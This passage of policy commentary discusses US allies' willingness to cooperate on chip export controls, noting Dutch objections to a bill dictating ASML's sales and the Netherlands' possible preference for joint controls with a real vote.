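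American allies have shown some willingness to cooperate. The Netherlands objects to the bill that would dictate ASML's sales, but it joined the US-led pact on chip supply chains in the same year. The Dutch government may accept joint controls more readily than orders, and because ASML is based there, it could ask for a real vote in return.
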